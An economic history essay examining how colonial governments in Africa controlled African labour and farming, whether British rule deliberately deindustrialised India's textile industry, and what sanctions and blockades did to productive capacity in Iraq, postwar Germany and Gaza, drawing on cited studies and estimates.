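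South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 stopped Africans from buying or renting land outside reserves that made up about 7 percent of the country. Many African families were then farming white-owned land as sharecroppers, using their own oxen and giving the owner part of the harvest. In the Orange Free State, the Act meant they had to work for the owner as labourers or leave. The government presented the law as racial segregation, but segregation alone cannot explain why Africans could stay on white farms as long as they worked for the owner. White farmers had long complained that tenancy let Africans avoid wage work.

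Cash taxes put pressure on families that grew their own food and sold little. In Kenya, Africans owed a tax on each hut, and men who did not pay it owed a poll tax. Someone in the family had to earn the money, but not necessarily by working for a settler. In Rhodesia's early years, many Africans paid by selling more grain and cattle, so taxation increased peasant production. In Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, African smallholders who relied on family labour came to provide a substantial part of the government's revenue. A tax that everyone pays alike pushes people into wage work only if they have no better way to earn the money.

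Some colonial governments taxed people less if they worked for Europeans. In 1901 Nyasaland, now Malawi, introduced a tax that estate workers paid at half the normal rate. The Cape Colony's Glen Grey Act of 1894 put a labour tax on men who had not worked outside their district for three months of the year. Cecil Rhodes, the colony's prime minister, said it would teach them the dignity of labour. Taxes of this kind directly lower people's outside option, meaning how well off they are if they refuse the work, by the difference between the two rates.

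Pass laws restricted a family's choice of employer without taking its land. Kenya's first settlers had to compete for scarce workers, who won large pay rises and often deserted. Some Africans lived on settler farms on fairly good terms, working a limited number of days in return for land or simply paying rent. According to Fibaek and Green, in *Labour Control and the Establishment of Profitable Settler Agriculture in Colonial Kenya*, this changed in the late 1910s. The Registration of Natives Ordinance and the Resident Native Labour Ordinance prohibited Africans from leaving the reserves without a pass, increased the work that tenants owed and set strong penalties for breaking a labour contract. Settlers then spent less on finding and keeping workers, who could no longer easily leave for a better offer from another farm.

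Crop bans limited what Africans could earn from the land they still had. Coffee suited farmers in the East African highlands because it needed fairly little labour and grew well among the plantains they ate. Kenya's settlers successfully lobbied for an almost complete ban on African coffee growing from the start of colonial rule in 1895. Officials justified the ban as a way to control plant disease and protect quality, but it also protected settlers from competition. Frankema and colleagues note that the colony expected Africans to build its infrastructure, work on settler estates and grow food, not to produce export crops.

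Kenya's settlers had reason to fear Africans growing coffee, as Tanganyika shows. Coffee grew in similar highlands there, and Britain also ruled the territory after Germany's defeat in the First World War, but neither power banned Africans from growing it. By the 1920s African growers dominated the industry, and the remaining European estates had to bring in migrants from far away because they could not rely on local labour.

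### How far did governments serve the settlers?

Fibaek and Green found no decline in African farming in Kenya between 1920 and 1945. African farm earnings rose in the districts that supplied labour, and the districts that sent the most workers did better than those that sent fewer. People also had to work fewer days to pay a year's taxes. These findings contradict the account, which Arrighi helped to establish, that settlers could prosper only once African farming had declined.

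Settlers' output per worker also rose as they switched from maize and barley to coffee and sisal. Yet the wages of unskilled farm workers stayed close to subsistence. According to the bargaining formula, better farming at home and more productive work on the estate should both have raised pay. Fibaek and Green argue that the pass and tenancy laws kept it down. Population growth may also have contributed, since by the 1930s Kenya's reserves were too small for the people in them.

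Paul Mosley's 1983 history of Kenya and Southern Rhodesia had already questioned whether governments used political means to obtain labour as widely as historians had assumed. His estimates suggest that from the 1920s Kenya mostly had more African workers available than employers wanted. Frankema and colleagues take this as a sign that the reserves had produced the labour supply settlers wanted. The colony's Labour Department kept reporting chronic shortages, but an employer who complains of a shortage may only mean that too few people will work for the wage he offers. The surplus Mosley estimated is compatible with either view because it does not show why so many people were looking for work.

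Governments also differed in how much they would do for settlers. Frankema and colleagues compare three pairs of colonies, each pair growing the same crop. All six administrations at first hoped that the export economy would rest mainly on Europeans.

| Colony | Crop | What the government did | Who came to dominate production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Rhodesia | Tobacco | Created reserves, charged rent outside them and restricted African commercial farming | European settlers |
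| Nyasaland | Tobacco | Halved the tax for estate workers until 1921, but created no reserves | African smallholders |
| Kenya | Coffee | Created reserves and banned almost all African growing until 1935 | Settlers, then African farmers from the 1950s |
| Tanganyika | Coffee | Never banned African growing, and encouraged it under British rule | African smallholders |
| Gold Coast (Ghana) | Cocoa | Prohibited European plantations once African cocoa was profitable | African farmers |
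| Ivory Coast | Cocoa | Used forced labour until 1946, and put settlers' needs before African farmers' | African farmers, after forced labour ended |

Frankema, Green and Hillbom (2014) noted in *Success and Failure of European Settler Farming in Colonial Africa* that only Southern Rhodesia's settlers kept their position into the later twentieth century. One reason settlers elsewhere did not is that they needed field hands, while a government funded by export duties gained from a large harvest no matter who grew it.

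In the Gold Coast, where taxes on trade supplied about three-quarters of the budget in the 1920s, officials protected African cocoa farmers, even at the expense of other Africans. Many cocoa farmers used slaves, and local officials resisted pressure from London to prohibit slavery because they feared that a ban would hurt the cocoa boom.

Nyasaland's settlers complained about labour costs as loudly as Rhodesia's, but they had less to offer the government. In the 1930s they paid seven times as much as Rhodesia's settlers to ship tobacco to the coast, and many were former soldiers who knew little about farming. The government dropped the lower tax rate for estate workers in 1921 and refused to bring it back. The number of settler farmers fell from 399 in 1921 to 171 in 1945.

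Rhodesia's settlers, by contrast, made profits early, which helped them win official support. They could also pay higher wages than Nyasaland's estates. By the mid-1950s migrants made up more than half of the workers on the settlers' tobacco farms, and Nyasaland was the largest source of migrants to the colony. These migrants had never lost land to Rhodesia's system of reserves, so Arrighi's argument explains only part of the settlers' labour supply.

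### Why Kenya opened coffee to African growers

Kenya's settlers lost their privileges gradually, beginning in the Great Depression. Customs revenue fell by about a third between 1928 and 1934, and the estates laid off workers who had no land to return to. Tanganyika didn't have this problem, because its smallholders could shift their labour back to food crops when export prices fell. In 1935 Kenya's government allowed a small elite of African farmers to grow coffee, though not in the highlands where European estates dominated. It kept the expansion slow until 1946, when high coffee prices led it to license African growers in more areas.

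By then the reserves were badly overcrowded. Settlers opposed enlarging them because they feared competition from African growers and a shortage of farmhands. These reasons are good evidence of intent, because they show that the settlers needed Africans to be short of land. But the settlers' influence was weakening. London had begun to favour colonial development, and Africans had served in the Second World War. In 1952 the Mau Mau uprising broke out, largely over land.

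The Swynnerton Plan, which the government adopted in 1954, gave African growers of export crops almost the same opportunities as settlers. It aimed to double coffee production by supporting both African family farms and European estates, which would keep employing landless people. African growers overtook the settlers during the 1950s.

Settlers needed legal protection because they were rarely the cheaper producers. According to Frankema and colleagues, African smallholders outcompeted them in five of the six colonies because the smallholders knew the local soils and climate better and could move family labour between food and export crops. Competition alone would have displaced the Europeans. West Indian planters also relied on legal limits on what people could do instead of plantation work. They came closest to relying on cheaper goods when they supported low duties on imported food, but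 they still needed the legislature to set those duties. Indian weavers faced both a colonial government and machine-made cloth that was cheaper than theirs, so it is much harder to separate the effects of policy and competition in their case.

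## Did British rule deindustrialise India on purpose?

British governments favoured British cloth over Indian cloth for much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but there is little evidence that they ruined Indian industry to make Indians easier to control. Most people who lost textile work lost it to machines, and by 1900 many of those machines were in Indian-owned mills. It is less clear when the decline began, or how much of it a government answerable to Indians would have prevented.

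### A quarter of the world's industry

India produced about 25 percent of the world's industrial output in 1750 and 2 percent in 1900. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) gives these figures, which come from estimates that the economic historian Paul Bairoch published in 1982.

A country's share of world manufacturing can fall even if its output doesn't. If India makes 25 units out of a world total of 100, and still makes 25 when the total reaches 1,250, its share drops from 25 percent to 2 percent. Much of the fall in India's share came from growth elsewhere in this way. In Bairoch's estimates, the industrialised countries' share rose from 27 percent in 1750 to 92.5 percent in 1913. China's fell from 33 percent to under 4 percent over the same period, although no European power governed it.

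Bairoch also thought India's industry shrank in absolute terms. In his index, India's industrial output per head falls from 7 in 1750 to 3 in 1860, while Britain's rises from 10 to 64. Even after allowing for population growth, India's total output would have fallen by roughly half. Williamson (2008), in *Globalization and the Great Divergence*, advises caution with these estimates, and figures for cotton cloth, India's main manufacture, show a much smaller decline.

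Nobody recorded India's total cloth output before the late nineteenth century, so Roy (2011), in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940*, estimated it from the cotton crop. In 1860 India had about 5 million acres of cotton, which yielded around 90 pounds of cleaned cotton an acre. Roy subtracted the 204 million pounds exported, a tenth of the rest for quilts and similar uses, and then a quarter of what remained for waste in spinning. That left 168 million pounds of yarn. Imports added 31 million pounds, and at 5.2 square yards of cloth to the pound, Indian weavers made about 1,035 million square yards.

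The same method gives 1,065 million square yards for 1820, so output had barely changed in 40 years. It fell to about 800 million by 1880, then recovered as Indian mills expanded. Imports rose so fast that the average Indian used about twice as much cloth in 1900 as in 1820. By 1940 consumption per head was three times the 1820 level, but Indian mills and handlooms supplied nearly all of it. Bairoch's estimate that industrial output halved by 1860 is hard to reconcile with these figures unless most of the fall came before 1820 or in trades other than cotton. Roy's figures cannot rule out a fall before 1820. One of his two estimates for 1795 assumes that people used as much cloth per head then as in 1820.

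### Inferring employment from prices

India held its first census only in 1872, but merchants and officials had recorded prices long before then. Clingingsmith and Williamson (2005), in *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent*, use those prices to infer how employment changed.

In their model, people make textiles, grow export crops such as cotton and opium, or grow grain. World markets set the prices of textiles and export crops. Grain is too costly to ship far, so its price depends on Indian harvests. Workers live close to subsistence, which means that when grain becomes dearer, their money wages have to rise too or they cannot eat. Someone who employs weavers then has to pay more for labour but cannot charge more for cloth. If *w* is the wage, *p* is the price of cloth and techniques stay the same, then

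growth in textile employment = −(growth in *w* − growth in *p*)/(1 − *γ*)

Here *γ*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much output rises when more people work. If *γ* is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to cloth prices reduces employment by about 2 percent. The industry can therefore shrink either because cloth gets cheaper abroad or because harvests fail at home.

Between the late 1760s and 1810, the price of cloth in India fell by more than 80 percent relative to grain, and wages more than doubled relative to cloth prices. Wages rose much less relative to cloth prices in England, so Indian cloth was losing its price advantage before British factories had taken over the trade. Indian textiles' share of the West African trade fell from 38 percent in the 1730s to 22 percent in the 1780s.

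Clingingsmith and Williamson divide the causes of deindustrialisation by period, without giving each a percentage. From about 1750 to 1810 they mainly blame poor harvests. The Mughal empire, which had ruled most of the subcontinent, had broken up into rival states. Many of the new rulers took half the crop or more, while the Mughals had taken at most 40 percent, and their wars drew men and bullocks away from farming. Droughts also became more common, from about one year in ten around 1735 to four in ten around 1813. From 1810 to 1860 the main cause was British productivity, together with cheaper shipping and the free trade that Britain imposed. After 1860 the decline slowed and eventually reversed.

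The account of the first period rests on very little wage data. The series has no observations between 1750 and 1807, and a straight line fills the gap. The grain price data are better, but the argument depends on wages having kept up with grain prices, which is an assumption of the model. Prices also cannot show how many people left the industry unless *γ* is known.

A further argument for domestic causes compares India with other poor regions. If cheap European manufactures were the main cause of deindustrialisation, the price of India's exports relative to its imports should have soared. It rose by only 29 percent between the early 1800s and the late 1850s, while Egypt's rose two and a half times in a shorter period. But India had been a major exporter of cloth, and this measure includes cotton cloth among its exports. When the world price of cloth fell, India's export prices fell along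 with its import prices. The ratio could therefore stay fairly steady while weavers' earnings from plain cloth collapsed.

### How many spinners and weavers lost their work?

*Essays in the Economic History of India* (Nagar, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, estimates employment more directly, by dividing output by what one person could make. A woman spinning full time produced about 37 pounds of yarn a year, so the 168 million pounds produced in 1860 would have needed about 4.5 million spinners. The output figures are mostly Roy's, so the two sets of estimates share many weaknesses.

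| Year | Hand spinners (millions) | Hand weavers (millions) | Yarn from Indian mills (million pounds) | Net cloth imports (million square yards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 4.35 | 2.65 | 0 | −25 |
| 1840 | 3.84 | 2.55 | 0 | 198 |
| 1860 | 4.54 | 2.57 | 0 | 825 |
| 1880 | 2.89 | 1.68 | 81 | 1,332 |
| 1900 | about 0.8 (assumed) | 2.84 | 573 | 2,118 |
| 1940 | 0.81 | 2.10 | 1,235 | 535 |

Hand spinning collapsed after 1860. Mill yarn was stronger and more even, and hand weavers were glad to buy it. Hand spinning had survived partly because British machines handled short-fibred Indian cotton badly. When the American Civil War cut off American cotton in the 1860s, manufacturers adapted their machines to Indian cotton, and the spinners lost that protection. By 1900 an Indian mill worker produced over a hundred times as much yarn as a woman at a wheel, and the country's roughly 133,000 mill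 workers together spun more than three times as much as all the hand spinners had in 1860.

Hand weavers fared better. Power looms were good at plain cloth, such as men's white dhotis, but the patterned borders and coloured threads of a sari slowed them down. Weavers of plain cloth had to change product or find other work. The 1872 census report on the Central Provinces (reprinted by NCERT, the Indian government's schoolbook publisher) describes the Koshti weavers as "unable to compete with the showy goods which Manchester sends". Many had left to work as day labourers in neighbouring Berar. But Nagar finds no long-run fall between 1800 and 1940 in the amount of rice the average hand weaver's earnings could buy, and there were more hand weavers in 1900 than in 1860.

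The number of hand weavers fell again, by about 740,000 between 1900 and 1940, because they had adopted the flying shuttle, a simple device that let one person weave faster. Demand for saris was limited, so as each weaver produced more, fewer weavers were needed. Imports cannot explain this second decline, because tariffs were rising and hand weavers were producing more cloth than ever.

Clingingsmith and Williamson date India's deindustrialisation to the century before 1860, whereas Nagar's thesis places most of the losses after it. The thesis's national estimates start in 1820, so for earlier years Nagar looks at Bengal, which had the largest export trade and should have suffered most from an early collapse. Weavers there used 23 to 25 million pounds of yarn a year in the first half of the eighteenth century and just under 30 million in the decades after the British East India Company took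 power in 1757. The figure fell to perhaps 25 million in the early nineteenth century, then rose again until 1860. Nagar accepts that the industry may have shrunk relative to a growing population before 1860, but Clingingsmith and Williamson think the number of textile workers itself fell.

Some places did suffer early. Dacca, famous for its muslins, lost around 13,000 weavers and 74,000 spinners of fine cloth between 1776 and 1846. This was a disaster for the city, but those workers were a small share of an industry that employed millions.

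The economic historian Amiya Kumar Bagchi made an influential case for a broader decline by comparing a survey of Gangetic Bihar from 1809–13 with the 1901 census. As Clingingsmith and Williamson read his data, the share of the population that depended on industry fell from between 22 and 29 percent to 8.5 percent. Most of the fall was in spinning. In *The Deindustrialization of India in the Nineteenth Century*, Vicziany (1979) criticised Bagchi's method in using the survey. Nagar suspects that the surveyor overestimated the population, but concedes that Bihar probably did lose many of its looms.

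Figures from two dates cannot show when between them the fall happened. Clingingsmith and Williamson place most of it in the first half of the nineteenth century, because censuses show little change in the share of industrial workers after 1881. But that evidence does not rule out a large fall in the 1860s and 1870s, when Nagar thinks the worst losses occurred. They also cite an estimate by the historian Om Prakash that textile employment fell by 3.6 million between 1850 and 1880, which fits Nagar's dates better than their own.

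*Indian deindustrialization revisited* (Nagar, 2026), an article in the *Economic History Review*, presents employment estimates for 1800 to 1940 and covers regional differences, weavers' living standards and new handloom technology. The numbers above come from the thesis, as does the attempt to separate the effects of trade from those of machines. The article's abstract does not mention that attempt.

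### Trade or machines?

The thesis compares the real India with two simulated ones, both closed to foreign trade. In one, people go on spinning and weaving with early nineteenth-century tools, which Nagar calls the "Gandhian" case after Gandhi's campaign for hand spinning. In the other, India adopts modern machinery from 1880. The difference in employment between the two simulations measures the effect of technology, and the difference between the simulation with machinery and the real, open economy measures the effect of trade.

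| Year | Real economy | Closed, with machines from 1880 | Closed, old tools | Trade's share of the total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 2.36 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 100% |
| 1880 | 1.69 | 1.85 | 3.30 | 10% |
| 1900 | 2.87 | 3.23 | 4.66 | 20% |
| 1940 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 6.48 | 6% |

*People working in weaving, by hand or in mills, in millions.*

With the old tools, India would have had 1.79 million more weaving jobs in 1900 than it did, but people would have had much less clothing. Machines account for 1.43 million of these jobs and trade for the other 0.36 million. Most are extra jobs that a growing population would have needed to fill if each weaver had kept producing as little as before, and few are jobs that someone had held and lost.

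How much of the gap trade explains depends on when the closed economy gets machines. The model assumes it has none before 1880, so trade necessarily explains the whole gap until then. By the thesis's figures, keeping out foreign goods in 1860 would have meant almost 700,000 more weaving jobs, an increase of nearly 30 percent. If a closed India had taken until 1900 to mechanise, trade would have explained the whole gap for another 20 years. That delay is plausible because India imported nearly all its textile machinery. Nagar acknowledges that mills in a country without trade would have been less productive than the model assumes.

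The simulations also leave out the policy nationalists wanted, which was to tax British cloth while still buying British machines. They do give a reason to doubt that such a tariff would have saved hand spinning, because mills in Bombay would have displaced the spinners instead of mills in Lancashire.

Bagchi did not think blaming technology settled the matter. According to a review of his essays in the Indian magazine Frontline, he found hardly any rise in mechanisation in Indian industry and argued that what mattered was whether displaced workers had other work. Nagar estimates that India lost about 3.7 million hand spinners between 1860 and 1900 and gained 133,000 mill spinners, which partly supports Bagchi's argument. Relative to population, mechanisation destroyed even more hand textile jobs in Britain, but as part of a much wider industrial boom. Nagar replies that India's mill industry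 was large by the standards of most countries and looks small only beside the country's population. He blames its slow growth on low output per worker, not on the government. Still, a large mill industry does not help a spinner who has lost her income if the mills do not hire her.

The mills mostly hired men. Spinning had paid badly, at around 3.25 rupees a year in Bihar, when a male labourer could earn about 8 rupees for 200 days' work. But women could do it at home, and custom kept many of them from working anywhere else. Nagar thinks the decline of home spinning probably weakened women's bargaining power within their families. Their economic independence shrank even in households that were saving money on cloth, and this could happen without anyone intending it.

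### What British policy was trying to do

Britain's first measures against Indian cloth were openly protectionist. Between 1701 and 1722 Parliament shut Indian cloth out of much of the English market to help English textile makers, although merchants could still sell it in Africa and the Americas. Britain did not yet rule Bengal, so this was one country protecting its producers from another's. The restrictions also affected only a small part of Indian industry. Roy estimates that even in 1795 India exported 1 to 2 percent of the cloth it made.

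The East India Company had much more direct power over weavers once it controlled Bengal. It paid them in advance, and its rules barred those who took the money from working for other buyers until they had delivered. Its agents could post guards on weavers who fell behind. Like the West Indian planters, the Company worsened people's alternatives so that they would accept its terms. But it needed them to keep weaving. It used tax revenue from Bengal to buy cloth, which it shipped to Britain, so ruining the textile industry would have deprived it of a convenient way to send wealth home.

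Indian nationalists called this transfer of wealth "the drain". Bagchi's *On Colonialism and the Indian Economy* puts it at more than 7 percent of Bengal's material output around 1795. The drain made Bengal poorer, but Clingingsmith and Williamson point out that it also supported demand for Bengal's textiles while it lasted. This extraction gave the Company a reason to preserve the weavers' capacity to produce. Nagar rejects the claim that the Company ruined Bengal's handloom industry, because weavers used more yarn after 1757 than before. That is a fair answer about output, but it doesn't show that the weavers were paid a fair price, since people who cannot sell to anyone else may work more for less.

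In the nineteenth century, British policy harmed Indian industry mainly through free trade. India's import duties averaged about 3 percent in 1885, compared with around 30 percent in the United States and Latin America. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, argued that independent countries could use tariffs to protect their industries while India had to leave its market open. This is the strongest part of the nationalist case. Even if machines did most of the damage and Britain meant Indian weavers no harm, British rule still denied India a choice that other countries had. The colonial government also harmed weavers directly by continuing to collect an old tax on looms in Madras until 1862.

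The excise on Indian mill cloth is the clearest evidence of intent. In 1894 the government of India needed money and restored a duty on imported cotton goods. Lancashire's manufacturers objected that this would protect their Indian competitors, and London insisted on a matching tax on the Indian mills. From 1896 both taxes stood at 3.5 percent on woven cloth, and the excise lasted until the 1920s. The government was deliberately cancelling the protection that the import duty would have given Indian industry. But the excise was small, did not apply to handlooms, and came after the worst losses among hand weavers.

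The excise was a deliberate attempt to hold back a competitor by making Indian mills sell less than they otherwise would have. But even this does not quite amount to deliberate erosion. Lancashire wanted customers, and it would have sold more cloth if every displaced spinner had found a better-paid job. There is no sign that anyone wanted to make the mill owners dependent on Lancashire.

If the colonial government had feared Indian industry, it could have done far more to stop it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts that rulers who might lose power will block new technology, and Nagar tests this against British India. He contrasts it with Qing China, whose rulers obstructed railways and mechanised cotton spinning because they feared losing political control. He knows of no technology that the colonial government in India blocked. It oversaw a large railway network, and Indian factory owners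 had little reason to fear that it would seize their property. Nagar also writes that industry paid almost no tax, which is a reasonable description apart from the excise.

If Britain meant to keep India as a captive market for its cloth, it had largely failed by 1940. India had 389 cotton mills by 1939, with more than 440,000 workers on the day shift alone. Imports fell from 44 percent of the Indian cloth market by value in 1860 to 33 percent in 1900 and 7 percent in 1940, helped by the tariffs that Indian mill owners won between the wars.

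Indian mills also displaced hand spinners abroad, as Lancashire had done in India. Around 1900 India's net exports of yarn were about 240 million pounds a year, much of it for China. Nagar estimates that making this much yarn by hand would have taken 6.5 million spinners, more than the number who had lost their work in India. Bombay's mill owners did not need to govern China to sell there, because their yarn was cheaper.

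The order of events also makes it hard to argue that Indians lost political power because they lost industry. The Company took control of Bengal in 1757, when the region's textile trade was flourishing, and the British Crown took over from the Company in 1858. The heaviest losses of textile work came after 1757 by most estimates, and after 1858 by Nagar's. Britain established its rule through soldiers and alliances with local elites, though a weaker Indian economy may have helped to prolong it.

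## What do sanctions, blockades and imposed industrial limits do to productive capacity?

Sanctions and blockades usually reduce what a country produces, sometimes severely and for years. They are less reliable at making its government obey. A ban can even strengthen local industry, since people who can no longer buy a product abroad have to make it themselves or do without.

### Changing a government's behaviour or keeping it weak

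A government may cut off trade to win a concession or to keep a rival weak. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) distinguishes between these strategies. Pape defines "economic sanctions" as measures that make a whole country poorer so that its government will change its political behaviour. "Economic warfare" reduces a rival's productive capacity so that it can make fewer weapons, and a "strategic embargo" does this by withholding a few critical goods. Pape calls a US threat to punish China economically over human rights a sanction, but the same threat over copyright part of a trade war, because Washington wants better commercial terms.

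Sanctions make it worse for a government to refuse a demand, because refusing means losing trade. If the government believes the threat, it may concede before it has lost anything. Economic warfare aims to weaken a rival's economy, so it achieves nothing until the damage is done, and the country waging it has no reason to stop while the rivalry lasts. Governments often want both concessions and damage, or begin by seeking one and later seek the other.

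### What sanctions cost in output and lives

Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated in 2015 that United Nations (UN) sanctions cut the yearly growth of a country's output per head by more than two percentage points. The effects lasted about ten years and left the country about a quarter poorer than it would otherwise have been. American sanctions did roughly half as much damage. In a later study, they and Jerg Gutmann found a smaller loss, about 2.8 percent over the first two years, but no sign of recovery in the three years after sanctions ended. Output can recover quickly if factories lack only spare parts, so a country that stays poorer has probably lost some of its capacity to produce.

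*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025, *The Lancet Global Health*) contains the best-known estimate of deaths from sanctions. Rodríguez and his colleagues compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, allowing for permanent differences between countries and worldwide changes such as new medical technology. They reweighted the data so that the unsanctioned countries resembled the sanctioned ones. Sanctions raised death rates by about 9 percent among children under five and by about 2 percent among people aged 60 to 80.

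By one estimate, unilateral sanctions, which the United States or the European Union imposes without the UN, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 percent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). The central figure is about five times the number of annual battle deaths and 3.6 percent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries.

The timing suggests that sanctions were the cause. Infant mortality rose by about 6 percent in the first three years of economic sanctions and by more than 10 percent from the seventh year on, but showed no unusual rise beforehand. Because badly run countries may attract sanctions, Rodríguez and colleagues also predicted sanctions from how differently a country voted from the United States and Europe in the UN General Assembly. But, as they acknowledge, a government that opposes Washington at the UN may also run its economy differently. For unilateral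 sanctions, the voting method shows a clear effect only among babies in their first year, so the total of 564,258 relies mainly on the simpler comparison.

That total also comes from applying an average effect to very large populations. If 564,258 is 3.6 percent of deaths in the sanctioned countries, those countries together had almost 16 million deaths a year, more than a quarter of the world's. The main estimates record only whether a country was under a given type of sanction, so a narrow measure counts as much as a near-total embargo. The study's additional tests do include measures of how comprehensive the sanctions were.

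Other evidence is mixed. Rodríguez and colleagues found no detectable effect of UN sanctions, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a review of earlier research, reports that UN sanctions shorten life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank critical of American sanctions, funded the *Lancet* study, and Rodríguez is an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. These facts don't make the estimate wrong, but they are reasons to want an independent replication.

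Sanctions kill people partly by cutting their incomes. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023) describes a study of American sanctions against guerrilla-controlled mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Infant mortality rose, apparently because families near the mines lost income. Sanctions mostly kill children and old people, so a country's workforce may remain largely intact while its population suffers badly.

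### How often do governments give in?

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott judged 40 of 115 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 1990 to be successes. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target gave way and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more.

Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. He argued that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear. By his count, sanctions worked about 4 percent of the time.

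Much of this gap comes from what each side counts as success. If a country under sanctions gives in after an invasion, Hufbauer's method can still credit the sanctions with part of the result, while Pape credits the army. Pape's stricter rule is better for judging whether sanctions can replace war, but less useful to a government that would use both. Elliott and Pape continued the argument the following year, Pape in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues extended the study to 174 cases and again found that about a third succeeded. Hufbauer later conceded in Cato Unbound that success is "in the eye of the beholder".

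The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the academic consensus on the success rate at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 percent for most targeted ones (CNAS, 2019). All these rates may miss the most effective threats, because a government that gives in early never comes under sanctions. Still, most governments that come under sanctions hold out. Pape argues that this is because nationalism makes people willing to suffer and rulers can shift the hardship onto their opponents.

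### Iraq in the 1990s

The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after its army invaded Kuwait. They stopped almost all trade, including the oil exports that paid for much of the country's food. A US-led coalition drove the army out early in 1991, but the UN kept the sanctions in place, now to make Iraq destroy its weapons of mass destruction.

Iraq's economy was badly damaged before sanctions began. According to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*, output per head fell by 57 percent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran. Sanctions then left the country unable to pay for repairs. A 2003 analysis by Iraq's health ministry suggested that health funding had fallen by 90 percent during the 1990s.

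A large survey that UNICEF carried out in 1999 with the Iraqi government's cooperation indicated that the death rate of children under five had roughly doubled in the areas the government controlled. Campaigners had been saying that half a million children had died since a smaller study in 1995, and the new survey seemed to support that figure. Researchers' estimates varied widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one of no more than 68,000 extra deaths between 1991 and 1996, and another of 380,000 to 480,000 between 1991 and 1998.

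The highest estimates of child mortality in Iraq under sanctions were probably false. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, report that surveys since 2003 have found no unusually high child mortality between 1991 and 2003. They conclude that Saddam Hussein's government manipulated the 1999 data to deceive the outside world. The government had a motive, because high child mortality was a strong argument for lifting the sanctions. Dyson and Cetorelli still accept that sanctions greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine. Child mortality did not fall substantially after 2003, and was still about twice that of most neighbouring countries when they wrote.

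The rations that Iraq's government introduced in 1990 probably prevented many deaths, but they also made millions of Iraqis dependent on Saddam Hussein's officials for food. The sanctions thus weakened Iraq against other countries while giving Hussein more control over its people.

Sanctions failed to make Iraq withdraw from Kuwait, and it took a war to force it out. They did better at limiting Iraq's military capacity. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991. Saddam Hussein had a reason not to rebuild his arsenal, because he wanted the sanctions lifted, and he could not easily have rebuilt it without oil money.

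### Limits on German industry after 1945

The Allies could impose much more on Germany, because they occupied it. In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, proposed stripping the Ruhr of its industry so that Germany could never again wage war. Roosevelt and Churchill briefly endorsed a version that would have made the country mainly agricultural. Neither government adopted the whole plan, but American occupation forces received orders that partly reflected it. They were to do nothing to rehabilitate the German economy beyond what the occupation needed.

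In March 1946 the four occupying powers agreed to hold German industry to about half its 1938 level. They capped steel output at 5.8 million tons a year, roughly a quarter of the prewar level, and banned some products, including synthetic rubber. This was economic warfare in Pape's sense, even though the fighting had ended, because the Allies wanted to reduce Germany's capacity itself. No German concession would have removed the reason for the limits.

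At first, shortages of coal, food and transport held production down, rather than the limits. In 1946, industry in the western zones was working at about a third of its 1936 level. But the policy soon became expensive for American and British taxpayers, who had to pay for Germany's food because it could not export enough to pay for its own. Germany's neighbours also needed its coal and machinery to rebuild, and the US government increasingly wanted western Europe to be strong enough to resist the Soviet Union. The Western Allies were losing more than they gained by keeping Germany poor and weak.

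In August 1947 the Americans and British raised the steel limit in their zones to 10.7 million tons and aimed to bring industry back to around its 1936 level. The Allies lifted most of the remaining controls in the early 1950s. France still feared German steel, but from 1952 it had a say over it through the European Coal and Steel Community, which put both countries' coal and steel under a common authority. By then West German industry was producing more than it had in 1936. It recovered fast partly because, despite bombing and dismantling, most of its machines and skilled workers were still there.

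### Gaza

Gaza's economy first became dependent on Israel while its people were getting richer. Israel captured the territory in 1967 and opened its labour market to Palestinians, and by the 1980s over a third of Gaza's workers had jobs in Israel. Their wages raised living standards, but local industry stayed tiny. The political economist Sara Roy, who did fieldwork there in the 1980s, called the result "de-development". She argued that an underdeveloped economy can still grow in a lopsided way, but that Israel was deliberately taking away Gaza's ability to grow at all by restricting its access to land, water, credit and markets.

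Israel later withdrew the jobs. It tightened permits during the 1990s, and in 2007, after the Islamist movement Hamas seized control of Gaza, it imposed a blockade by land, sea and air. Egypt kept its border with Gaza mostly shut. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated in 2020 that the closure and repeated military operations had cost Gaza 16.7 billion dollars between 2007 and 2018, about six times Gaza's yearly output. Income per head fell by 27 percent over those years, and unemployment rose from 35 to 52 percent.

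Israel says the blockade is for security and that it has to control anything that could serve a military purpose. Hamas, which is committed to fighting Israel, fired thousands of rockets from Gaza and used cement to build tunnels. Security explains the limits on cement, pipes and some chemicals. It explains less well why Israel also kept out coriander and chocolate until 2010, or why it banned nearly all exports, although Israel points out that militants had attacked the crossings. An American diplomatic cable from 2008, which WikiLeaks later published, reported that Israeli officials meant to keep Gaza's economy "on the brink of collapse" without pushing it over the edge.

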